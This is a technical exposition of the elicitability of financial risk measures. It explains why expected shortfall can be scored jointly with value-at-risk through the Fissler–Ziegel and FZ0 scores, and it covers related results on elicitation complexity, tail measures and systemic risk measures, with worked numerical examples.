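VaR, ES and the mean are all distortion risk measures, which reweight the probabilities of large losses. For a loss that is never negative, the measure is the area under h(P(Y > x)), where h increases from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1. For the mean, h(p) = p. For VaR, h jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. For ES, h(p) = p/τ up to τ and 1 beyond it. Kou and Peng proved that only the mean and the quantiles are elicitable among these measures.

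Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, gave a shorter proof, which generalises the example of A and B. They take a loss with two possible values, the larger of which has probability λ, and mix it with a sure loss of equal risk in proportions p and 1 − p. The mixture has the same risk only if

h(λ) = h(λ) h(1 − p(1 − λ)) + (1 − h(λ)) h(pλ).

For loss B, λ is 0.05 and p is 0.5. With the h for expected shortfall, the left side of the equation is 0.5 and the right side is 0.625, so the equation fails. It holds for every λ and p only if h is a straight line, as for the mean, or a single jump, as for a quantile.

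Distortion measures all satisfy comonotonic additivity. Two losses are comonotonic if both rise with a common factor, so that neither offsets the other, and additivity means that the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. Wang and Ziegel trace the conflict between this property and elicitability to two kinds of averaging. Comonotonic additivity requires a measure to be linear when we average the sizes of losses, quantile by quantile, while elicitability concerns what happens when we average probabilities. Only the mean is linear in both senses. VaR is not linear when we average probabilities, but it is still elicitable because convex level sets restrict only mixtures of distributions with the same VaR.

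Expectiles lack comonotonic additivity. Suppose a bank with the uniform loss sells a guarantee that costs it 100 whenever that loss exceeds 90. The 0.9-expectiles are 75 for the original loss and 50 for the guarantee, but 120 for the two together, so the bank gets a diversification credit of 5 even though the guarantee pays out exactly when its other losses are worst. The corresponding ES values are 95, 100 and 195, so ES gives no credit.

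### Which measure is best?

| Measure | Coherent | Comonotonically additive | Elicitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VaR | No | Yes | Yes |
| ES | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expectile above level 1/2 | Yes | No | Yes |

The mean has all three properties but does not measure the tail. Wang and Ziegel do not recommend any single measure for every situation. Others argued for one measure over another, especially after the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing VaR with ES.

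Kou and Peng favour median shortfall, the median of the losses in the tail rather than their mean. It is elicitable because it is the VaR at half the tail probability. For the uniform loss it is 95, the same as ES. They argue that it is also more robust than ES. They fitted two models of daily returns to the S&P 500 index from 1980 to 2012, one with normal shocks and one with heavier-tailed shocks, and forecast the risk of a $1 million portfolio. At the 97.5% level, switching to the heavier tail raised ES by $2,104, or 10%, and median shortfall by $1,111, or 6%. The smaller increase does not show that median shortfall is more accurate, because a risk measure ought to respond to a heavier tail if that tail is real. Emmer and colleagues make a similar point about outliers in insurance, where very large claims are facts and not measurement errors.

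Median shortfall also does not depend on the sizes of losses in the worst half of the tail. If the top twentieth of the uniform loss stretched from 95 to 1,000, median shortfall would still be 95, while ES would be 320. Kou and Peng reply that ES can also fail to reflect disasters. They construct tails in which a possible loss grows without limit while ES stays constant, because the loss becomes rarer as it grows. If its probability stayed fixed, ES would grow without limit, while median shortfall might not change.

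They also question subadditivity itself, citing Bank of America's 2008 purchase of Merrill Lynch as a merger that created risk. They add that diversification does not help when tails are extremely heavy. The result they cite applies to tails so heavy that the mean is infinite, where neither ES nor an expectile gives a usable number.

Ziegel called for more research on expectiles, and Bellini and Di Bernardino (2017), in *Risk management with expectiles*, concluded from theory and market data that expectiles are "perfectly reasonable alternatives" to VaR and ES. One practical obstacle is choosing the level. Fernandes and colleagues note that an expectile is lower than ES at the same level, so a regulator who wanted to keep capital unchanged would have to raise the level. No single level would match ES for both the uniform loss and the altered loss, because it would have to be about 0.997 for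 the first and 0.976 for the second.

Emmer and colleagues judged ES the best of these measures in practice. They found expectiles less intuitive and worried that expectiles, which lack comonotonic additivity, could conceal concentrations of risk, as in the example of the guarantee. They did not consider the lack of a score decisive, partly because one can evaluate a forecast of the whole distribution instead, or approximate ES by quantiles. With τ = 0.1, their approximation is the average of the quantiles at levels 0.9, 0.925, 0.95 and 0.975. This gives 93.75 for the uniform loss, close to the true 95, but 431 for the altered loss, whose ES is 545. They recommended inspecting the most extreme observations by hand, and conceded that validating ES takes more data than validating VaR with the same certainty.

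## How does forecasting the quantile as well make expected shortfall scorable?

Mixing two losses raises expected shortfall (ES) above the average of their separate ES values only if the losses have different quantiles, or values-at-risk (VaR). If two losses have the same VaR and the same ES, every mixture of them does too. Although ES alone does not have convex level sets, the pair (VaR, ES) therefore does, so a score for the pair is not ruled out. Fissler and Ziegel found one. The forecaster reports both numbers and receives a single penalty, whose expected value is lowest only when both are right.

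### Scoring several numbers at once

A functional with k components is k-elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score S(x₁, …, xₖ, y), where x₁ to xₖ are the reports and y is the outcome. If each component is elicitable on its own, the vector is k-elicitable, because we can add up the separate scores. The weighted interval score for epidemic forecasts is such a sum over 23 quantiles.

A vector can also be k-elicitable when one of its components is not elicitable alone. The standard example is the mean and the variance. Squared error elicits the mean of Y, and it also elicits the second moment, which is the mean of Y². Anyone who knows the mean and the variance can calculate the second moment, because it equals the variance plus the square of the mean. So we can ask for a mean x and a variance v, convert them to a second moment v + x², and add two squared errors:

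S(x, v, y) = (x − y)² + (v + x² − y²)².

For the uniform loss between 0 and 100, the expected score is lowest at x = 50 and v = 833. Because this score squares y², it requires the mean of Y⁴ to be finite, but Fissler and Ziegel give a similar score that requires only the mean of Y² to be finite.

The conversion is an instance of Osband's revelation principle. If a one-to-one function converts one vector of functionals into another, either both are elicitable or neither is. To score a report of the new vector, we convert it back into the old one and apply the old score.

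The revelation principle does not provide a score for ES, because ES averages the losses beyond a threshold that changes with the distribution, whereas the variance is a simple function of two expectations. Before Fissler and Ziegel's work, the only known elicitable vectors with a non-elicitable component were those that the revelation principle produces.

### Why a joint score seemed impossible

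A proposition in Osband's 1985 thesis would have ruled out a joint score for (VaR, ES). Under this proposition, if one component of a vector is a quantile, every strictly consistent score for the vector is a sum of two parts, one for the quantile and one for everything else. A joint score would then have the form S₁(q, y) + S₂(e, y), where q is the reported VaR and e the reported ES. With q held at the true VaR, S₂ would be a strictly consistent score for ES alone, and no such score exists.

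Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation*, reached a similar view by asking which vectors have scores that are not sums of scores for the components. They showed that vectors of expectations and vectors of ratios of expectations have such scores, and conjectured that no others do, apart from one-to-one transformations of these. They also showed that convex level sets do not guarantee that a vector is elicitable, so (VaR, ES) could have convex level sets and still have no score.

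Acerbi and Székely nevertheless proposed a score for the pair in 2014. They proved only that the true pair has a lower expected score than nearby reports. Fissler and Ziegel proved that the true pair has a lower expected score than all other reports and found many more such scores, refuting both Osband's proposition and the conjecture.

### Building the score

The construction starts from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev in the previous section. Let (y − q)₊ be the amount by which the loss y exceeds q, or zero if it does not, and let

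B(q, y) = q + (y − q)₊/τ.

The expected value of B is never below ES, and it equals ES when q is the VaR. For the uniform loss with τ = 0.1, the expected value is 95 + (q − 90)²/20, which has its minimum of 95 at q = 90.

B on its own is a valid score for VaR, but it does not involve the reported ES, e. When q is correct, ES is the mean of B, but scoring e as a forecast of that mean, with B as the outcome, can give a wrong q a better score. Savage's scores for a mean have the form φ(z) − φ(e) − φ′(e)(z − e), where z is the outcome and φ is convex. Normally no report can change φ(z), but here z is B(q, y), so the forecaster can lower φ(z) by choosing a different q. With squared error and e equal to the mean of B for each q, the expected score is the variance of B, which is 308 at the true VaR of 90 and 0.33 at q = 99.

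The remedy is to drop the term φ(z). Writing ψ for −φ, which is concave, we are left with

S(q, e, y) = ψ(e) + ψ′(e)(B(q, y) − e).

Suppose that ψ is increasing and strictly concave. For any fixed e, the slope ψ′(e) is positive, so the expected score is lowest when the expected value of B is lowest. That happens when q is the VaR, and the expected value of B is then ES. The expected score becomes ψ(e) + ψ′(e)(ES − e), which is the height, at the point ES, of the line that touches the curve ψ at e. A tangent to a strictly concave curve lies above the curve everywhere except at the point where they touch. Hence

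E S(q, e, Y) ≥ ψ(e) + ψ′(e)(ES − e) ≥ ψ(ES),

and both inequalities are equalities only if q is the VaR and e is the ES.

The proof needs a finite mean and a unique quantile. Suppose a loss is 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every q between 0 and 100 then gives B an expected value of 100. The score still singles out the correct ES of 100 but cannot distinguish between these values of q.

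### The FZ0 score

If ψ is the logarithm, the score is

S(q, e, y) = (y − q)₊/(τe) + q/e + log e − 1.

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017) named this score FZ0 in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*. Their formula is written for returns, so it has minus signs where this one has none. For the correct report (90, 95) in the running example, a loss of 40 scores 4.50 and a loss of 98 scores 5.34. The table gives expected scores for this report and four others.

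| Reported VaR | Reported ES | Expected value of B | Expected FZ0 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 95 | 4.554 |
| 90 | 110 | 95 | 4.564 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 99.05 | 4.596 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 4.605 |
| 80 | 95 | 100 | 4.607 |

The report of 99 and 99.5 beat the correct report on ES in the previous section's two-step method, but it scores worse than the correct report under FZ0, as it should.

The amount by which the expected score exceeds its minimum has two parts:

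[ES/e − log(ES/e) − 1] + [E B(q, Y) − ES]/e.

The part in the first brackets is zero when e is correct. It has the same form as the score econometricians use for volatility forecasts, and it penalises an ES that is too low more than one too high by the same factor. For the altered loss, with a correct VaR, reporting half the true ES raises the expected score by 0.307, and reporting double raises it by 0.193. The other part is the expected pinball excess of the VaR report divided by τe.

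The difference between two forecasters' FZ0 scores does not depend on the unit of measurement. Converting all losses and reports from dollars to cents raises every FZ0 score by log 100, so the differences stay the same. Patton and colleagues proved that, when VaR and ES are both positive, FZ0 is the only score for the pair with this property, up to rescaling and terms that do not affect comparisons.

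### Which other scores are possible?

We can add any consistent quantile score for VaR to the score built above. This gives the Fissler–Ziegel (FZ) class:

S(q, e, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − (1 − τ))(g(q) − g(y)) + ψ(e) + ψ′(e)(B(q, y) − e),

where g is increasing or constant. Fissler and Ziegel proved that, if VaR and ES can take any values with ES at least as large as VaR, and the class of distributions is rich enough, every sufficiently smooth, strictly consistent score for the pair has this form, apart from terms that depend only on the outcome.

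Their proof uses a version of Osband's principle for vectors. For a single number, the slope of the expected score is the expected identification function times a weight h(x). For k numbers, the score has k slopes, one for each report, and the identification function V has k components. The principle then states that

∇ E S(x, Y) = h(x) E V(x, Y),

where ∇ collects the k slopes and h(x) is a k × k matrix that does not depend on the distribution. When every component of E V is zero, x is the true vector and all the slopes must be zero as well. Both sides are averages over outcomes, so they change linearly when we mix distributions. A linear quantity that vanishes whenever k others vanish is a weighted sum of those k, and the weights are the entries of h.

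The principle requires the following conditions:

- The class contains all mixtures of its members, and every allowed report is the true value for some distribution in the class.
- The functional has both a strictly consistent score and an identification function.
- The expected score has continuous slopes.
- For each report x away from the edge of the allowed set, the class contains k + 1 distributions whose vectors E V(x, Y) surround zero, as the corners of a triangle surround a point inside it when k = 2.

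The last condition ensures that the functional can vary in every direction. Osband's proof assumed instead that the class contains every distribution on finitely many points. Fissler and Ziegel could not have used that assumption for ES, because VaR is not unique for some of those distributions.

Most matrices h do not correspond to any score, because differentiating the expected score with respect to two reports must give the same result in either order. How much this restricts h depends on the functional, as two examples show.

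Suppose a forecast reports two quantiles, q₁ and q₂, at levels a₁ and a₂. The expected identification functions are F(q₁) − a₁ and F(q₂) − a₂, and their slopes are the densities f(q₁) and f(q₂). The mixed second derivatives of the expected score must be equal, which at correct reports requires h₁₂ f(q₂) = h₂₁ f(q₁). This must hold for every distribution with these two quantiles, and the densities at the two points can vary independently, so h₁₂ and h₂₁ must both be zero. Applying the same test to incorrect reports shows that h₁₁ depends only on q₁ and h₂₂ only on q₂. Integrating then shows that the score is a sum of two separate quantile scores.

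For VaR and ES, we can use V₁ = 1{y ≤ q} − (1 − τ) and V₂ = e − B(q, y). Again h₁₂ and h₂₁ must be zero. But the expected value of V₂ changes with q as well as with e. Its slope in q is −E V₁/τ, so the order of differentiation does not matter only if

∂h₁₁/∂e = −h₂₂/τ,

and h₂₂ depends on e alone. The solutions are h₂₂ = −ψ″(e) and h₁₁ = g′(q) + ψ′(e)/τ, which lead to the FZ class. If h₁₁ did not depend on e, h₂₂ would be zero and the score would not respond to errors in ES. The weight on an error in VaR must therefore depend on the reported ES, so the score cannot be a sum. For FZ0, this weight is 1/(τe).

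The weight h₁₁ explains a restriction on Acerbi and Székely's score. They use squares, for which ψ is decreasing when ES is positive, and compensate with an increasing g. The weight on an error in VaR is then Wq − e, where W is a constant chosen in advance, so it is positive only if ES is less than W times VaR. A W of 2 is enough for the uniform loss, but not for the altered loss, whose ES is about six times its VaR. Fissler and Ziegel note that the right W may not be obvious in practice.

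A vector of expectations falls between these two cases. Each component is elicitable on its own, so a sum of separate scores works, but so do scores that are not sums. *Higher order elicitability* (Ziegel, 2017) gives these as Savage's scores with a convex function of several variables, which can contain products of different reports.

### Corrections to the theorem

*Supplement to "Erratum"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) corrected several of the conditions. Integrating a score's slopes along a path from one report to another recovers the score. The original formula used a path that could leave the set of allowed reports, and it lacked an assumption that V is bounded near each combination of report and outcome. Brehmer had identified both gaps. In the corrected version, any path inside the set works, provided the set has no holes.

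A more serious error was in the conditions meant to guarantee consistency. If the allowed reports form an unusual set, a score can satisfy the original conditions and still favour a false report. In one counterexample, τ is 0.05 and the loss is certain to be 0, so VaR and ES are both 0. Lower scores are better, but the true report scores −2, while a false report with a VaR of −2 and an ES of 1.8 scores about −11.6.

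The corrected theorem adds a condition on the set of allowed reports. Roughly, it must be possible to move from any report towards the true one in steps that stay within the set and never raise the expected score. The set of all pairs in which ES is at least VaR satisfies this condition, so the result for (VaR, ES) still holds. The set of all pairs with positive ES, which is the natural one for FZ0, also satisfies it. The supplement also weakens a claim about the weights in h, which cannot be negative but may be zero at some points.

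When Fissler and Ziegel published their theorem, they did not know whether every conditionally elicitable functional with an identification function belongs, as ES does, to some k-elicitable vector. The theorem does cover weighted averages of ES at several levels, if the forecaster also reports the VaR at each level. For a single VaR, *Risk Functionals With Convex Level Sets* proves that, under a continuity assumption, the matching ES is the only coherent and comonotonically additive measure jointly elicitable with it.

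### Ranking pairs

A forecast can have a better joint score than another but a worse ES. In the table, the report (80, 95) has the correct ES but the worst expected score, while (90, 110) scores much better although its ES is 15 too high. Even a smaller error in VaR can outweigh that error in ES. The report (85, 95) has an expected score of 4.567, which is still worse than the 4.564 for (90, 110).

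Errors in VaR and ES raise the expected score by different amounts. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) calculates the curvature of the expected score at the true pair for scores with constant g. The curvature is f(VaR)ψ′(ES)/τ in the VaR direction, where f is the density of the loss, and −ψ″(ES) in the ES direction. For FZ0 and the uniform loss, the first is 9.5 times the second, so a VaR that is wrong by 1 raises the expected score almost ten times as much as an ES that is wrong by 1. The ratio varies between losses because it depends on the density at the VaR.

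An error in the VaR report also changes which ES report scores best. A forecaster who reports a VaR of 80 gets a better expected score with an ES of 100 than with the correct 95, because 100 is the expected value of B at q = 80. When the VaR is wrong, the best ES report is always too high. Fissler and Ziegel explain in the supplement that some interaction between the reports is unavoidable. If moving any one report towards its true value always improved the expected score, whatever the other reports were, each component would be elicitable on its own.

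Researchers often also check ES forecasts separately. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), for example, evaluates forecasts with FZ0 and with a diagnostic that measures how much the returns in the tail differ from the ES forecasts. Such a diagnostic can reveal bias in the ES forecasts, but it is not a strictly consistent score.

Strict consistency justifies comparing two (VaR, ES) forecasts only when one of them is exactly right, as Fissler and Ziegel point out in their work on order-sensitivity, so it does not guarantee a complete ranking. Its guarantee also applies only to expected scores, not to the scores on any one day. Coelho shows that on a day when the loss exceeds neither forecaster's VaR, the difference between their FZ0 scores does not depend on the loss, and a forecaster whose VaR and ES are both lower gets the better score. For example, after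 a loss of 40, the report (80, 95) scores 4.40, better than the 4.50 of the correct report.

### When ES can be negative

FZ0 contains log e, so it works only if ES is positive. Patton and colleagues consider this a safe assumption for financial returns at tail probabilities between about 0.01 and 0.10, where the worst outcomes are almost always losses. The assumption can fail elsewhere. An insurer that counts premiums as negative losses may have a line of business that makes money even in its worst years, and then that line's ES is negative.

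Other choices of ψ avoid the problem. Ziegel lists two that Fissler, Ziegel and their colleagues have used, each with g(q) = q. In terms of losses, they are ψ(e) = −exp(−e) and ψ(e) = −log(1 + exp(−e)). Both are increasing and strictly concave for every e, positive or negative. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses the second, whose slope is a logistic function.

However, these scores depend on the units of the losses. At the uniform loss's ES of 95, the slope of −exp(−e) is less than 10⁻⁴¹, so the part of the score that involves ES is negligible and the score is in effect a pinball score for VaR. If we divide all losses by 100, ES is 0.95 and the slope is about 0.39, so errors in ES affect the score noticeably. Anyone who uses such a score has to choose a sensible unit first. According to Patton and colleagues, when ES can have either sign, there is generally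 no FZ score whose differences don't depend on the units.

If ES is positive, ψ can also be based on a power of e. With ψ(e) = √e and constant g, multiplying all losses and reports by 4 doubles every score, so changing units cannot alter a ranking. Ziegel notes that similar scores exist for every power below 1 except 0, for which FZ0 is used instead. The function eᵇ is not strictly concave when b is 1 or more, so scores of those degrees work only on a restricted set of reports, as with the score of Acerbi and Székely, which uses squares.

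### Fitting models with the joint score

We can also use the joint score to fit a model. We write VaR and ES as functions of past data with unknown parameters, then choose the parameters that minimise the average score over a historical record. Earlier methods usually obtained ES less directly, for instance by assuming a distribution for the returns or by estimating an expectile and converting it.

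Patton and colleagues fitted several such models by minimising the average FZ0 score. In one, each day's VaR and ES depend on the previous day's values and on two corrections. The first depends on whether the latest return fell beyond the VaR. If it did, the second compares the size of the return with ES. On other days the size of the return has no direct effect on the next forecasts. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, apart from technical conditions, but it uses the data less efficiently than a correct, fully specified distribution would. In tests using daily returns of four international stock indices from 1990 to 2016, the new models outperformed forecasts from standard volatility models and from rolling windows of past data.

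They also proved that, under suitable conditions, the estimated parameters approach the true ones as the record grows, and they derived margins of error. Their results extend to a method James Taylor proposed independently. Taylor fitted VaR and ES by maximum likelihood with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and two exponential tails. Its negative log-likelihood is an FZ score, so the method can be valid even when returns do not follow that distribution.

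Someone who fits a model controls both the VaR and the ES estimates, so they can estimate VaR first and then ES without the problem that arises between competing forecasters. The expected value of B is flat at the true VaR, so a small error in the VaR estimate hardly affects the ES estimate. For the uniform loss, using a VaR of 89 instead of 90 changes the resulting ES only from 95 to 95.05. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) relies on this property to estimate ES with neural networks, and estimates the quantile only because ES depends on it. It contrasts this approach with earlier work that trained a shared network for both quantities on a joint FZ score.

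Zhang and Godin apply the joint score to decisions that unfold over time. They offset the risk of an option on four bank stocks by trading the stocks every day for a year. They define the risk on each day as the ES of the next day's cost plus the risk that remains after it. To estimate this, they train neural networks to predict VaR and ES by minimising a joint score over simulated one-day steps. This avoids simulating many possible next days from each situation, then many further days from each of those, as a direct calculation would require. One network predicts VaR and another predicts the nonnegative gap between VaR and ES, so ES is never lower than VaR.

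They compared six choices of ψ at levels from 92.5% to 99%. The logarithm and a fractional power gave the most accurate risk estimates when the simulations contained enough extreme outcomes. At the most extreme levels, where such outcomes were scarce, functions that level off, such as the arctangent, could give better and more stable results.

Since costs can be negative, Zhang and Godin add a constant C to the ES forecast e before taking the logarithm. A large C makes the score flatter and training harder, because the curvature of log(e + C) is inversely proportional to the square of e + C. They therefore shift the predicted risk by a constant at several points in the year to keep it in a range where the score is more curved. The shifts do not change the best trading strategy, because VaR and ES are translation invariant. Without the shifts, training was unstable or failed to converge.

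## How many numbers must be reported to score other tail measures?

Expected shortfall (ES) requires two numbers, because a forecaster must report value-at-risk (VaR) with it. Other measures may require one number, several or infinitely many. The elicitation complexity of a functional is the smallest k for which some elicitable vector of k numbers determines it. The reported vector is scored with a strictly consistent score, and the functional is calculated from it. The variance, for example, has complexity two, because the mean and the second moment determine it.

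A functional can have complexity one without being elicitable. The square of the mean is an example. It equals 1 for a sure loss of 1 and for a sure gain of 1, but 0 for a fair coin toss between them. Its level sets are therefore not convex, so it has no strictly consistent score. Its complexity is still one because it can be computed from the mean, which is elicitable.

### Why the count needs a restriction

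Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced elicitation complexity in 2008. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) shows that without some restriction every functional would have complexity one. The probabilities F(r) at all rational numbers r determine a distribution. There are countably many of them, so a one-to-one code can pack them into a single real number. The forecaster reports this number, and the scorer decodes it and applies a proper scoring rule to the whole distribution. The number is therefore elicitable, and it determines ES and every other functional of the distribution. This saves the forecaster no work, since she still has to forecast the whole distribution.

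Frongillo and Kash exclude such codes by requiring the report to have an identification function with as many components as the report has numbers. A single-number code doesn't meet this requirement, because one equation about an expected value cannot identify a single distribution in a rich class. Means, quantiles and expectiles all meet the requirement.

Lambert and colleagues instead required each reported number to be elicitable on its own, which can greatly change the count. For example, if a loss has m possible values, eliciting the probability of the most likely one takes m − 1 numbers under their rule. Under a slight extension of Frongillo and Kash's rule, it takes two, the most likely value and its probability. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) therefore urges caution in interpreting elicitation complexity. The counts below use Frongillo and Kash's rule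 unless stated otherwise.

### Spectral risk measures

ES is the lowest expected value of a score, reached by reporting VaR. Frongillo and Kash proved that the construction from the previous section works for any functional that is the lowest expected value of a score for k numbers. Such a functional is jointly elicitable with those numbers, so its complexity is at most k + 1.

Scoring expected shortfall (ES) usually requires reporting at least two numbers, because any elicitable report that determines ES also determines value at risk (VaR). Suppose two loss distributions have the same such report. Every mixture of them then has that report too, and therefore the same ES. But mixing two distributions raises ES above the average of their ES values unless they have the same VaR, so these two must have the same VaR.

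A spectral risk measure with finitely many weights is a weighted average of ES at tail probabilities τ₁ to τₖ. For the uniform loss between 0 and 100, ES is 95 at τ = 0.1 and 99 at τ = 0.02, so with equal weights the measure is 97. The forecaster reports 97 together with the two matching VaRs, 90 and 98, but does not need to report the separate ES values. The score is

S = ψ(e) + ψ′(e)(w₁B₁(q₁, y) + … + wₖBₖ(qₖ, y) − e),

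where e is the reported measure, the w's are the weights, and each Bᵢ is the function B from the previous section with τ = τᵢ. As before, ψ is increasing and strictly concave. Frongillo and Kash proved that k + 1 numbers are also necessary if the class of distributions is rich enough. If the weights are spread over a continuous range of levels, the argument above implies that the report must determine every quantile in that range, so no finite number is enough.

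The same method applies to the expectile, which minimizes an expected asymmetric squared error. Frongillo and Kash call the minimum value of this expected error the variantile, and it measures spread. A forecaster who reports the variantile must also report the expectile. For the uniform loss at level 0.9, the variantile is 187.5 and the expectile is 75.

### Range value-at-risk

Range value-at-risk averages the losses between two quantiles and ignores the sizes of those beyond the upper one. With τ₁ = 0.02 and τ₂ = 0.1, it is 94 for the uniform loss, the average of losses between 90 and 98. We can also calculate it from two ES values:

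(τ₂ES₂ − τ₁ES₁)/(τ₂ − τ₁) = (9.5 − 1.98)/0.08 = 94.

Like the spectral measures, it is a distortion risk measure other than the mean or a quantile, so by Kou and Peng's theorem it is not elicitable alone. We also cannot use the spectral score, because of the minus sign. Let D be the left side of the formula with B₂(q₂, y) in place of ES₂ and B₁(q₁, y) in place of ES₁. The correct q₂ minimizes the expected value of D, but the correct q₁ maximizes it, so a forecaster could improve her score by misreporting q₁.

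A pinball score for q₁ with a large enough weight W removes this incentive:

S = ψ(r) + ψ′(r)(D − r) + W × pinball(q₁, y),

where r is the reported range value-at-risk. Since τ₁B₁ is the pinball score for q₁ plus τ₁y, the net weight on that pinball score is W − ψ′(r)/(τ₂ − τ₁). This must be positive for every r, so the slope of ψ needs an upper limit. The slope of −log(1 + exp(−r)) is always below 1, so W = 12.5 is enough here. The expected score is then lowest only at the correct report, which consists of 94 and the two quantiles, 90 and 98.

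### Measures applied to the tail distribution

ES is the mean of the tail distribution, the distribution of losses in the worst fraction τ of cases. For the uniform loss with τ = 0.1, the tail distribution is uniform between 90 and 100. We can also apply other measures to it, such as the 0.9-expectile, which is 97.5. Unlike an ordinary expectile, this tail expectile doesn't change if the losses below 90 become smaller.

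The tail expectile is not elicitable on its own. At τ = 0.1, a sure loss of 18 has a tail expectile of 18, and so does a loss that is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. But a fair coin toss between the two has a tail expectile of 19.5.

Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, show when adding VaR solves the problem. Let S*(x, y) be a strictly consistent score for the measure we apply to the tail, such as the expectile. If S* increases with the outcome y for every report x, then

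S(q, x, y) = 1{y > q} S*(x, y) + (1{y ≤ q} − (1 − τ)) S*(x, q)

is strictly consistent for VaR and the tail measure together. For any fixed x, this is a quantile score with g(y) = S*(x, y), plus a term that does not involve q, so the best q is the VaR. When q is the VaR, the expected score is τ times the expected value of S* under the tail distribution, so the best x is the tail measure.

Squared error falls as y rises toward x, so it does not always increase with y. We can often fix this by adding a function of y alone to S*, which does not change which report is best. For the expectile, Fissler and colleagues use a Bregman function based on φ(x) = x²/(1 + |x|), whose slope stays between −1 and 1. Adding 2y then makes the score increase with y.

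They also proved a converse, that if VaR and a tail measure are jointly elicitable, the measure applied to the tail must itself be elicitable. Variance is not elicitable on its own, so reporting VaR alongside the variance of tail losses is not enough to score it. Reporting both VaR and ES alongside it is enough, because the mean and variance of the tail distribution are jointly elicitable.

### Λ-quantiles

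A Λ-quantile is a quantile whose probability level depends on the size of the loss. It is the lowest x at which F(x) ≥ Λ(x), where F(x) is the probability of a loss no larger than x and Λ(x) is a chosen function that replaces the fixed level 1 − τ. Suppose Λ is 0.9 for losses below 85 and 0.8 for losses of 85 or more. The Λ-quantile of the uniform loss is then 85, because F(x) stays below 0.9 for all losses under 85, and F(85) = 0.85 is above 0.8. Like ordinary quantiles, Λ-quantiles exist even when the mean is infinite.

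The natural score has slope 1{y ≤ x} − Λ(x), so its expected value has slope F(x) − Λ(x). In *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope*, Bellini and Liebrich (2026) proved that this score is strictly consistent among distributions with a finite mean for which F is below Λ up to some point and above it afterwards. They assume nothing about the shape of Λ beyond measurability. Within this class, a Λ-quantile can be scored without reporting a second number.

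If Λ increases, F can cross it more than once. Suppose Λ is 0.8 for losses below 84 and 0.9 for losses of 84 or more. The Λ-quantile of the uniform loss is 80, but F is below Λ again between 84 and 90. The expected score rises by 0.08 as the report moves from 80 to 84, then falls by 0.18 as it moves from 84 to 90. The incorrect report of 90 therefore has a lower, and so better, expected score than the correct report of 80.

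For some choices of Λ, no score works for all distributions. Bellini and Liebrich consider functions Λ that do not oscillate infinitely often just to the right of any point. For these, the Λ-quantile has convex level sets exactly when, at every point where Λ starts to rise, its value is no higher than its limit from the right. The function in the last example meets this condition, but convex level sets do not guarantee that a score exists.

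### Skewness and kurtosis

An identification function may need fewer numbers than a score. Kurtosis, a rough indicator of heavy tails, is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance. Two numbers, the mean m and the fourth central moment c, are enough for identification because they are the only values for which Y − m and (Y − m)⁴ − c both have expected value zero. But Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that a score for the fourth central moment requires four numbers, such as the averages of Y, Y², Y³ and Y⁴. In general, the nth central moment requires n numbers, as Frongillo and Kash had conjectured. Skewness requires three numbers and kurtosis requires four.

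The proof first shows that the report must determine the mean. Suppose two losses have the same report, and mix them with weights 1 − t and t. Every mixture has the same report, so the nth central moment cannot change with t. This moment is a polynomial in t whose tⁿ coefficient is proportional to the nth power of the difference between the two means, so the means must be equal. The expansion of (y − m)ⁿ combines the lower moments with weights that depend on m, and Jia shows that covering a range of means takes n numbers.

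### CoVaR and other systemic risk measures

Systemic risk measures describe the losses of one institution when another, or the whole market, is in trouble. Let X be the market's loss and Y a bank's loss.

- CoVaR is the VaR of Y on days when X is at or beyond its own VaR.
- CoES is the ES of Y on those days.
- Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is the mean of Y on those days.

Suppose X is the uniform loss and Y is half of X plus an independent amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 50. With τ = 0.1 throughout, the bank's ordinary VaR is 77.6, its CoVaR is 92.5, its CoES is 95.2 and its MES is 72.5.

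Fissler and Hoga (2021), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts Using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, show that none of the three has convex level sets. Each has a joint identification function when combined with the VaR of X or, for CoES, with both the VaR of X and CoVaR. But Fissler and Hoga also prove that, under smoothness conditions on the expected score, these combinations are still not elicitable.

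Osband's principle shows why for MES. Let q be the reported VaR of X and m the reported MES. The identification functions are 1{x ≤ q} − (1 − τ) and 1{x > q}(m − y), and a score's slopes must weight them by a matrix h. Differentiating the expected score with respect to q and m must give the same result in either order. At a correct report, this requires

h₁₂τ = f(q)[h₂₁ − h₂₂(m − μ)],

where f is the density of X and μ is the average of Y when X equals q. Distributions with the same VaR and MES can differ in both f(q) and μ, so h₁₂, h₂₁ and h₂₂ must all be zero, and the score cannot respond to errors in MES. For ES, Y is X itself, so μ equals q, and h₂₁ = h₂₂(m − q) solves the equation.

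### A two-part score

Fissler and Hoga replace the single score by a pair of scores, an approach they call multi-objective elicitability. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the VaR forecast for X on every day, for example with the pinball score.
2. On days when X exceeds that forecast, score the systemic forecast, for example with a pinball score for CoVaR or squared error for MES. On other days, this part of the score is zero.
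3. Average each part over the whole record and compare forecasters in lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. The forecaster with the lower first average wins, and the second average matters only if the first ones are equal.

In expectation, only the correct pair of forecasts beats all others. A pair with an incorrect VaR loses to it in the first part, and a pair with the correct VaR but an incorrect systemic forecast loses to it in the second.

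Applied literally, this order gives VaR too much importance. In the example above, a forecaster who reports a VaR of 90 and an absurd MES of 0 beats one who reports 89 and the correct MES of 72.5, because the first has the lower expected pinball score (4.500 against 4.505). Two real forecasters almost never have exactly equal average pinball scores, so their systemic forecasts would hardly ever affect the ranking.

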